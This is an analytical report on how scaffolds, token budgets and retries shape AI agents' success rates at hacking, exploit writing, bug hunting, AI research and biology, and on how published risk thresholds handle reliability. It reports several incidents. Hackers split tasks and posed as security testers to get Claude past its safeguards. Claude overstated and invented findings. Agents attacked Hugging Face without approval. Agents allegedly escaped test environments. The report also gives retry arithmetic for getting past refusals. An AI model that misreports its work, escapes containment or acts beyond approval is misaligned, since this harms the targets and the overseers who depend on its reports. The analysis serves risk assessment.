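The test was nearly too easy for these models. It contained only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, but solved the sixth on every attempt only after AISI removed the cap. A tester who saw only the capped runs would have thought GPT-5.5 was unreliable on that task, when the cap was keeping it from finishing.

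AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the effect of the token cap across the whole collection. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's 80% horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the most capable models, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, new models would take about a year to make gains this large. The 14-hour figure is less certain because the longest task in AISI's earlier account of the collection took 12 hours.

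This comparison is unusually clean because the model and scaffold are the same at both budgets. AISI can use the same runs for both, counting a run as a failure at the lower budget if it had not succeeded within that many tokens. This method may exaggerate the effect a little, because an agent told it had few tokens might have used them more sparingly.

Part of the explanation is that long tasks take a lot of text. AISI found that a task a person could do in a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour's task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. No model finished "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. The agent also uses extra tokens to test its work and correct mistakes. AISI thinks this is why larger token budgets help most in fields such as hacking, where tests give clear results.

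Feedback also matters here. In the hacking tests, the agent learned whether it had completed the task, as someone breaking into a computer usually does. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of feedback on other work. On a set of expert-level questions, letting models submit further answers raised the share solved by 25 percentage points when they were told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they weren't. On software problems the difference was smaller, 16 points against 13.

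A larger token budget makes an agent more dangerous only if attackers were previously limited to the smaller one. AISI's cap applied only to its own tests, and an attacker could always have spent more, so lifting the cap corrected an underestimate of what people could already do. The extra tokens are also cheap. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with the security company Irregular, reports that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

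The same work gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. AISI points out that such a rise could push a model past a dangerous-capability threshold. But a patient attacker may gain nothing from the larger budget per attempt. Fifty million tokens are enough for 25 attempts of 2 million tokens. With a 5% chance of success on each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 72%, compared with 30% for one long attempt.

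This calculation works only if failed attempts have no consequences and each short attempt has a 5% chance of success. The second condition often fails because some tasks need a long run. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and no number of shorter attempts would have solved those tasks. An attacker who gets one chance at a monitored network would also choose the long run.

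Irregular proposes measuring this trade-off by the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. For hard tasks, the cost per success first falls as the budget rises, because more attempts get far enough to succeed. It then rises, because the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the highest success rate is therefore not usually the one with the lowest cost per success.

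### Multi-stage attacks and browser exploits

Irregular's tests fall between AISI's short tasks and its ranges. CyScenarioBench consists of multi-stage attacks in which the agent must plan, adapt and recover from failures. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once.

An average like that can rise because the agent solves more scenarios or because it solves the same ones more often. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports an earlier test in which GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of 11 scenarios at least once and averaged 28% over all attempts. If every scenario had the same number of attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 44% of the time on the scenarios it solved at least once, and GPT-6 Astra about 66%. The share of scenarios solved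 at least once rose from 64% to 90%. Both rates grew by between 40% and 50%, so greater reliability contributed about as much to the higher average as solving more scenarios did. This is only a rough estimate because the two sets of scenarios were slightly different.

McFadyen and colleagues made the same separation more carefully, with up to 12 models on the same tasks. They counted a task as within reach if the model solved it in at least two of five runs, then measured how often the model solved those tasks. On hacking tasks, newer models did better on both measures, and reliability improved most on the harder tasks. Reliability also rose on mathematics, software and general knowledge, but not clearly on medical questions. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than the ones before them on 10–30% of tasks, depending on the collection.

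GPT-5.6 Sol's 28% on easier scenarios shows a stage of occasional success that AISI never saw on Zero Energy. Irregular similarly described the model as "unreliable" at carrying out many kinds of attack from start to finish. Testers who want early warning therefore need tests at several levels of difficulty, because models may go from always failing a very hard test to passing it consistently, with no stage of occasional success in between.

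Irregular also tests narrower skills. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 100% on attacks against simulated networks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85%. Its success rate on avoiding detection barely rose, from 51% to 52%. Avoiding detection matters a great deal wherever a failed attempt can raise an alarm, but neither of AISI's ranges penalised agents for being detected.

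GPT-5.6 Sol's scores also differ between Irregular's two reports, falling from 56% to 51% for evasion and from 91% to 85% for software flaws. The model had the same name in both, so gaps of five or six points in these tests may not reflect a change of model, but the rise from 27% to 59% is far larger.

On real software and devices with no planted flaws, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. AISI also calls Zero Energy hardened, but seems to use the word differently. Zero Energy is a network that follows good security practice, while Irregular's hardest challenges are individual products with their full defences in place.

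In early 2026, Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to take control. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000 in total, produced two working exploits. In April 2026, Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced 181. *Section 3*, a set of notes on that model's safety report, gives the number of attempts as 250, five from each of 50 starting points. The success rate therefore rose from below 1% to 72%.

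The exploits were less powerful than the name suggests. Opus 4.6's exploits worked only in a test environment where Anthropic had removed some of the browser's defences, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed the flaws. Almost all of Mythos Preview's successful runs also relied on the same two flaws, whatever their starting point. The 72% figure is therefore closer to a measure of how often the model could find and exploit one usable flaw than of how many different flaws it could exploit.

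Attackers develop exploits on their own computers, where failures raise no alarm and they can check whether an exploit works. Someone with $4,000 and Opus 4.6 could already expect about two working exploits. At a success rate of 72%, the same person needs an average of 1.4 attempts per working exploit instead of a hundred or more. The higher rate makes exploits faster and probably cheaper to produce, but they were already possible without it. It may still change who can attack and how many targets they can afford, particularly because software makers keep fixing flaws and an exploit loses value with each day it takes to write.

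### Separating the model from the scaffold

Most of these comparisons changed the model. Some changed other things at the same time.

| Comparison | What changed |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones" | The model |
| Two checkpoints of Mythos Preview | The model, though not its name |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy | The model |
| 2.5 million and 50 million tokens on short tasks | Only the token budget |
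| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on Irregular's tests | The model, and possibly the scaffold |
| Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on Firefox | The model and the test procedure |

Irregular's entry is uncertain because, for its tests on real software, Irregular reported the success rate of whichever scaffold did best. If different scaffolds suit different models, part of a gain from one model to another may come from the scaffold.

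None of the comparisons changed only the scaffold, so none reproduces the opening example. AISI says its simple scaffold lowers success rates, and Zorz reports that AISI names better scaffolds, larger budgets and human guidance as ways to improve on the Zero Energy results. But in its work with Irregular, AISI could not quantify how much the scaffold and the model each contributed. Anthropic says its researchers built scaffolds in which Mythos Preview turns flaws into exploits without human help, but it does not compare success rates with and without the scaffolds.

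The closest thing to a scaffold experiment is a small study by Lebovic (2026), *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*. It tested models with downloadable weights on ten simulated break-ins. DeepSeek v4 Pro did worse than GLM 5.1 but approached the tasks differently, and Lebovic concludes that the two together can do more than GLM 5.1 alone. Testing DeepSeek v4 Pro by itself would have shown a weaker model and no reason for concern, but its release made existing models more useful to attackers because a scaffold could now combine them.

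The missing experiment would not be especially expensive. Ten runs with each scaffold would clearly show a change as large as the one from 1 in 30 to 29 in 30. Detecting a rise from 30% to 60% would take about 100 runs in total, or about $17,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy.

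## Evidence from real attacks, bug hunting, AI research and biology laboratories

Outside test suites, the evidence comes from case reports, company statistics and a few trials with people. It seldom gives a trustworthy success rate, partly because nobody repeats a real break-in many times to measure how often it works. It can still show what limited an attempt. If the agent's own errors were the obstacle, a more reliable agent would have overcome it. If there was also an easy and accurate way to catch those errors, better software around the same model might have been enough.

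### An espionage campaign run mostly by Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers attacked roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

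Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work on its own. People chose the targets and approved the riskier steps, such as moving from surveying a network to attacking it, using stolen passwords, and deciding which data to take. This took little time. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on a break-in and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing it. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a stolen database and the review took five to twenty minutes. If all 30 targets had needed both reviews at their longest, people would have spent 15 hours on them in total.

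The hackers' scaffold did much of what the engineers' rework did in the opening example. It tracked each attack's progress so that Claude could resume it days later. It also split each attack into small tasks for separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the hackers told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Most of their tools were standard open-source programs, and their own contribution was connecting them.

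Anthropic doesn't estimate how well Claude would have done without this scaffold. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives some idea of how much a better scaffold can add. The institute spent two weeks improving the scaffold of a leading model, which raised its success rate on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold also needed only about 13% as many tokens as an unoptimised one to reach a 25% success rate. The increase in success rate is useful, but far smaller than the jump from 1 in 30 to 29 in 30.

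Claude often overstated its findings to the hackers and occasionally made them up. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a critical discovery. The hackers had to check everything it claimed, and Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Software could catch the first of those errors far more easily than the second. Trying a password shows at once whether it works, although a failed login may alert the target. Checking whether a "discovery" is already public requires knowledge of what is public, and a second model might make the same mistake. The group already had an automatic check for its exploits, because a working exploit made the target's system send back a signal.

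A state-backed group can easily spare a few hours for review, so unreliability probably did more to slow this campaign than to limit it. It would be a greater obstacle for a novice, who couldn't tell a real finding from an invented one. Anthropic doesn't explain why most of the targets weren't breached. The reason may have been Claude's errors, good defences, or Anthropic banning the accounts as it found them over ten days. "A handful out of 30" is therefore a poor estimate of the agent's success rate.

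The case may also be unrepresentative. Anthropic can see only how people use Claude and can report only the campaigns it detects. It doesn't say which version of Claude the hackers used, but any version from September 2025 is now old. On METR's software tasks, the 80% horizon grew almost sixfold between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Invented findings may have become rarer since the campaign, but evidence from that campaign can't show by how much.

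Later incidents involved agents that no human was directing. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* describes one from July 2026, in which agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. The agents reached a real company's systems without human approval, but Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

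In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents allegedly escaped from test environments, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). A count of incidents can show that agents are able to escape, but measuring how reliably they do so also requires the total number of runs. Eighty escapes would mean that the agents escape dependably if they came from a hundred runs, but almost never if they came from a million.

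### Finding software flaws by running the code

Bug hunters often have a better way to check their findings than the spies had. If an input makes a program crash or reveal data it should protect, anyone can confirm the flaw by running the program with that input.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, built its AI Cyber Challenge around this kind of proof. The two-year competition ended in August 2025, when seven teams entered systems that had to find and fix flaws in real open-source software without human help. The security company Trail of Bits (2025), which came second, explains that teams scored points for finding flaws, proving they existed and patching them. Speed and accuracy also counted.

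DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams' systems found 54 and patched 43 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in the software. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and produced patches for 11.

In the semi-final a year earlier, the systems had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%, compared with 86% and 68% in the final. Each finalist received $2 million to improve its system between the two rounds. But language models also improved during that year, and the final used different challenges, so the gains can't all be attributed to engineering.

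These totals also make the individual systems look more thorough than they were. DARPA counted a flaw as found if any of the seven systems found it, which resembles pass@7 with seven different agents. The runner-up's system found 28 flaws and patched 19. Even if all 28 were among the 63 planted flaws, it found only 44% of them.

DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports a cost of about $152 per success, where a success could be a proven flaw, a patch or a correct assessment of a bug report. The teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. They sent the models 1.9 million queries, about 800 per success, which would not be workable if a person had to read every answer.

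### What proof does to false alarms

Testing suspected flaws by running the program can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose a model flags 1,000 suspicious places in a program, of which 50 are real flaws. Without a check, an engineer has to read 950 false alarms to find them. If the system first tries to trigger each suspected flaw by running the program, and appears to succeed for 40 real flaws and one false alarm, the engineer receives 41 reports, of which 40 are right. The check raises the share of correct reports from 5% to 98%, but it also discards ten real flaws.

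In the AI Cyber Challenge, three of the 11 patches for unplanted flaws came without a proof that the flaw existed, so a system that discarded every unproven suspicion would have missed them. The finalists differed on how much to risk on such submissions, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025).

Microsoft has since built a similar system, MDASH ("multi-model agentic scanning harness"), for its own software. It uses several models to find flaws, validate them and help fix them. Several of its developers came from Team Atlanta, which won DARPA's competition. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) says they brought an understanding of how much engineering a leading model needs before it can audit software like a professional.

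MDASH helped researchers find 16 flaws in Windows' networking and login components, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft MDASH agentic AI security system tops vulnerability discovery benchmarks*. The news site MyAINews reports that MDASH raised no false alarms in tests with planted flaws. How much this shows depends on how many chances it had to raise one. With 20 chances, a perfect record would still be compatible with a false alarm rate of 14%. To measure how much validation helped, Microsoft would also have to count the false alarms the models raised before validation.

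Validation works less well for patches. A single crash proves that a flaw exists, but no single run proves that a patch has closed it and broken nothing else. Engineers have to rely on tests, which are imperfect verifiers and so limit how reliable patching can become. In DARPA's final, the systems found six unplanted flaws in C programs but patched none of them. All 11 of their patches for unplanted flaws were for Java programs. An attacker only needs to check that an exploit works, which is usually easier than checking a repair.

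### Why defenders gain from dependable bug hunting

The same reliability can help defenders more than attackers, because an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender ideally finds them all. Suppose a program has ten exploitable flaws, and a scan finds each with the same probability, independently of the others.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Attacker finds at least one | Defender finds all ten |
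|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 0.0006% |
| 86% | practically 100% | 22% |
| 99% | practically 100% | 90% |

An erratic scanner is already good enough for the attacker, so better reliability adds almost nothing to their chance of finding a way in. For the defender, better reliability turns a hopeless task into one that usually succeeds. Defenders can also repeat a scan as often as they like, because scanning their own code raises no alarm. Ten independent scans, each with a 30% chance of finding any given flaw, would find all ten flaws 75% of the time.

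According to Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026), attackers have always had the advantage because code changes every day while security reviews happen only at fixed times. A cheap, reliable scanner could check each change before it reaches customers.

Repeated scans help less if the scanner misses the same difficult flaws every time. An attacker with the same scanner would miss them too, but one with a different model might find them, so defenders have a reason to use several models, as MDASH does. A flaw also remains dangerous until someone writes a patch and users install it. Attackers can get the same tools, since DARPA's finalists agreed to publish their systems as open-source software. Defenders therefore gain the advantage only if they scan first and patch quickly.

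### How often agents finish research tasks at OpenAI

Developers track how much AI research agents can do. The research isn't harmful in itself, but AI that builds better AI could speed up every other capability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, estimates how often agents finish the tasks the company's researchers give them. The table shows the share completed without human help, as EconoTimes reports it.

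| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Unreliability is a limit here, since the agents still fail more than half of the time in both groups. Human help makes up for some of it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes earlier OpenAI data, from January to July, in which more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

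Success falls more slowly with task length than Ord's original half-life model predicts. If tasks in the longer group take twice as long on average, the model predicts a success rate for that group of 5% in March and 21% in October. The actual rates fit a Weibull curve with κ of about 0.45 in both months, below the 0.6 typical of AI models in METR's data. But researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and they may delegate a long one only when it looks easy for an agent.

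OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise since March doesn't isolate the change in capability. The models and scaffolds also changed. The increase is good evidence that agents became more useful to OpenAI's researchers, but not that any particular model became twice as reliable.

Agents' success rates varied with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Engineers can test such code by running it, so agents can have a low success rate even on work that is easy to check.

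When a person has to check an agent's work, the time saved can grow faster than the success rate. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and reviewing the agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the attempt has failed, the researcher does the whole task by hand. Delegating saves an average of 11 minutes per task at a 23% success rate and 53 minutes at 46%. The time saved grows almost fivefold when the success rate doubles, because the review still takes half an hour.

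This matters for harmful work that needs expert review. An agent that fails too often isn't worth supervising, but a moderate gain in reliability can make it worth supervising long before it can work alone. If success takes no effort to recognise, as with a password, the time saved simply doubles.

EconoTimes reports that the median researcher's use of agents in October was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September.

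### Written plans and laboratory work in biology

Checking results takes far longer in biology than in software, and the gap between a good plan and a working result is wider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which non-experts wrote plans for a laboratory procedure involving viruses. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

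The AI group's odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times the internet group's, but its success rate was less than 4.7 times as high. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible plan, for example, 54% of the AI group would have. AISI scores plans out of ten, and a score below five means that something essential is missing. To validate the scoring, it had some of the AI-written plans tested in a laboratory. A feasible plan could work if capable people carried it out, but the study doesn't show that the people who wrote the plans could have done so.

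In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five laboratory tasks that model parts of the work of producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use language models. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and they could try each one as often as they liked. Staff judged the results without knowing which group they came from.

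| Result | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the task of growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed that task, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The groups did not differ significantly in the main result, completion of the three core tasks. People with language models did better at growing cells, but the difference just missed significance for the full groups (p = 0.059). It was significant among people who attended regularly (p = 0.025). People with language models also completed that task about six days earlier on average.

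The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The results can still rule out a very large benefit. If language models had multiplied the odds of finishing by 4.7, as they did for written plans, about 19 of the 77 people would have completed the core tasks instead of 4. That would be 3.8 times the internet group's rate, which is above the confidence interval's upper limit of 2.6. Much of the models' help with planning therefore did not carry over to laboratory work.

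Language models did seem to help people get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the language model group than of the other group completed the step. After seeing how few people had finished, the team added an analysis of all the tasks together. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

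Part of the problem was that the models gave useful instructions for routine work but often made mistakes in a task that required detailed design. People with language models requested their first materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the right ones about as often. A novice has little chance of noticing such an error without a laboratory test. In one task, the test was accurate but took up to a day to return results, and a failed result did not necessarily explain what had gone wrong.

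Even a model that never made mistakes might not have been enough. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because people learn manual skills better by watching than by reading. People who used the models more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. But AISI reports that in its own unpublished studies, novices who consulted a model more often during an experiment were more likely to succeed. That doesn't prove that the model helped, because persistent people may both ask more questions and do better work.

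The trial also tested models that are now old. At the start, participants could use models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. GPT-5 became available only in August 2025, with about two weeks left. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case, or of what novices could do with a scaffold built for laboratory work. Nobody in the trial had such a scaffold, so the results can't show whether reliability engineering would have helped. They also can't show that participants could have completed a whole project, because the trial provided the laboratory and materials and tested the tasks separately.

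### Screening many designs

Experts with a laboratory can use a much less reliable model. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), Samuel King and colleagues used AI to design complete genomes for phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They tested nearly 300 designs, and 16 produced working phages. The Evo models they used were trained on DNA sequences instead of ordinary text and did none of the laboratory work.

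A success rate of between 5% and 6% would be poor for an agent working alone, but it was enough for screening. If each design succeeded independently at that rate, testing a little over 50 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one working phage. Laboratory tests verified which designs worked, so the researchers could tolerate most of them failing.

The success rate of 16 in nearly 300 designs also depended on the judgement of the experts who chose which designs to test. It can't be compared with the 5% of novices who finished the core tasks in the trial, because that figure counts people attempting a whole sequence of tasks rather than individual designs. If a better model raised the success rate per design to 29 in 30, experts would need about one test per working phage instead of about 18, but someone without a laboratory still couldn't carry out that test.

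## How published risk thresholds treat success rates

The danger of a given success rate depends on who is using the model, so a risk threshold has to account for the user. Many published thresholds do, but hardly any include a success rate, a number of attempts or a budget.

### What the thresholds measure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place even during development.

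Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, new weapons of those kinds, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but none for hacking. Anthropic also separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it does not promise to follow if other companies don't.

California's SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI leave much of the wording to the companies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets both. The risks it covers include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Those figures measure the size of the harm, not how often an agent would succeed in causing it.

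| Threshold | User | Numbers | Words that stand in for a success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biology | Novice with basic technical training | None | "meaningful" assistance |
| OpenAI, High, hacking | Not named | None | "removes existing bottlenecks" |
| OpenAI, Critical, hacking | The model, without human help | None | "functional" exploits in "many" systems |
| OpenAI, Critical, self-improvement | The model | Progress at five times the 2024 pace | "sustainably for several months" |
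| OpenAI, tier 2, hacking | Small organisations | None | "consistency in operations" |
| OpenAI, tier 2, loss of control | The model | None | "reliably evade detection" |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | None | "significantly help" |
| Anthropic, automated research | The model | Cost within a factor of five of human researchers, or a doubled pace of progress | "fully substitute" |

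The Critical threshold for hacking describes what a model "can" do without specifying a success rate. By that wording, both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview could exploit Firefox, although Opus 4.6 succeeded in under 1% of its attempts and Mythos Preview in 72%. The word "many" in the threshold doesn't specify a success rate either, because it refers to the number of systems an agent can break into, not the number of attempts it needs for each.

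"Reliably" and "consistency" come closer to specifying a success rate, but OpenAI gives no figures for them. A model that evades detection 80% of the time and one that does so 99% of the time might both count as reliable. If each had to evade detection on fifty occasions, the first would almost certainly fail at least once, while the second would have a 61% chance of succeeding every time.

Reliability indirectly affects whether an agent meets Anthropic's cost limit. Suppose each attempt at a research task costs a tenth as much as a human researcher, and checking the result costs a fifth as much. An agent that succeeds once in thirty attempts costs nine times as much per success as the human, which is over the limit. An agent that succeeds 29 times in thirty costs about a third as much as the human. A better scaffold alone could bring an agent within the limit.

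Both companies are more explicit about reliability when they describe safeguards. Anthropic recommends that, at the higher thresholds, even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to "reliably jailbreak models", or get past their safeguards. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies pass^k to refusals by giving an attacker a set number of attempts and passing the model only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The companies could define dangerous capabilities in the same terms.

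### Pass marks behind the thresholds

OpenAI uses success rates in the tests that inform its decisions. It sets "indicative thresholds", which are scores that suggest a model may have reached High or Critical. For example, one test has 322 questions about solving problems in virology experiments. OpenAI set the threshold at 31%, roughly the score of an expert who does better than 80% of other experts, and GPT-6 Astra scored 56%. Astra passed three of the four thresholds for High in biology, but it passed one of them only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct to avoid underestimating the model.

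These marks measure how well a model answers questions, not how often a novice relying on it would complete a laboratory project. OpenAI acknowledges in its governance framework that some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability but that a high score doesn't prove the model has it. The system card gives scores for hacking but no pass marks.

### How hard testers have to try

Under OpenAI's framework, testers should elicit a model's capabilities using the highest settings, a version that rarely refuses, and the "best presently-available scaffolds", to approximate what a capable attacker could get out of it. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, the tests should also account for further training by outsiders. OpenAI regards each result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds keep improving.

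This rule would have helped the testers in the opening example only if the better scaffold already existed. Otherwise they would have measured a success rate of 1 in 30 and noted that it might rise. OpenAI says it accounts for this uncertainty but gives no method for estimating how far a score could rise.

The main text of Anthropic's policy has no comparable rule about scaffolds. Anthropic commits to putting "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, and to publishing its evaluations. The policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 admission that some earlier evaluations lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, which takes the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought these tests were unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. But best-of-N is among the simplest forms of reliability engineering, and any attacker who can recognise success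 would use it.

### What sets off a new assessment

Whether a better scaffold leads to new tests depends on who built it. OpenAI's framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold existing safeguards don't cover. Its examples include agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff use them, and significant new features for an existing model. The framework could therefore require new tests if OpenAI itself put an old model in a much better scaffold.

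If outsiders built the same scaffold, there would be no new deployment. OpenAI says it follows developments in elicitation and repeats its evaluations "as needed", so OpenAI decides when a repeat is needed.

Anthropic relies more on a schedule. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. It also publishes an analysis between reports when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. A new scaffold around an old model wouldn't trigger this extra analysis, but the next report would cover that model again. Anthropic doesn't commit to rerunning old tests with new scaffolds.

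For models covered by EU law, OpenAI's governance framework requires an updated report if something materially undermines the earlier conclusion that the risks were acceptable. Its examples include further training, a serious incident, and new integrations into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip the update if a model's capabilities "have not materially changed". But someone would have to test the model in current scaffolds to know that, and the exemption could excuse OpenAI from doing those tests.

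### How OpenAI decided that Astra was "Critical"

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level. A model meets the Critical threshold for hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

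After a few days of evaluations, OpenAI announced on August 7 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It tightened security and paused work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold, and it released Astra two days later with additional safeguards.

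Much of the published evidence shows that Astra could succeed, but not how often. In ExploitBench, models try to exploit 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Each model gets five attempts at each flaw and earns full credit if any attempt gains full control of the program. Astra scored 100%. An agent that succeeded in only 60% of its attempts at each flaw would solve 99% of the flaws on average, and would have about a two-in-three chance of a perfect score.

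OpenAI also suspected that Astra had learned about some of these flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The most direct evidence came from long trials on a real browser and operating system. Astra worked in OpenAI's standard coding scaffold with up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model that share the work. Experts supervised but gave no advice. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. In the operating system, it took less than 12 hours to turn an unknown flaw into a way for an ordinary user to gain more control. OpenAI doesn't report how many of these trials failed.

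The missing success rate matters less for the first route to Critical, where one exploit developed in private may be enough, than for the second, where defenders may notice each failure. The published evidence for the second route was weaker, since Astra avoided detection 52% of the time and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra's capability in terms close to those of the first route.

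It is also debatable whether the evidence covers "many" systems. OpenAI's trials covered one browser and one operating system, though Irregular also used Astra to find previously unknown flaws in phones and cloud databases. OpenAI's framework doesn't specify how many systems are enough or how well defended they must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, had already raised concerns about the hacking thresholds in particular.

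OpenAI was cautious and strengthened its safeguards before it knew whether Astra was dependable. That was sensible, because measuring dependability takes time. The AI Security Institute did not report until December that Astra had solved Zero Energy in all 11 completed runs. If OpenAI had first required a high success rate on such a test, it might have acted months later.

The 2025 framework also called for halting further development at the Critical level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. In practice, work that met the new security rules continued. On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework to cover safeguards throughout training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the change to the July incident, which involved a different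 model.

### Improvement after release

A decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold is based on the scaffolds and budgets that testers tried. The AI Security Institute's work on scaffolds and token caps showed that success rates can rise without a new model. A model that was just below a threshold at release could therefore cross it later.

A company that runs the model on its own servers can still respond by monitoring use, strengthening its filters and banning accounts. These safeguards also have to withstand retries. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick models into helping with attacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, at least one of ten requests would get through 59% of the time. Monitoring helps because the company may notice a failed request and stop the user before another succeeds.

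### Models that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models lose most of these options because anyone can download the weights. Users can remove the safeguards, run the model without monitoring and build any scaffold around it, and the developer can't recall the copies.

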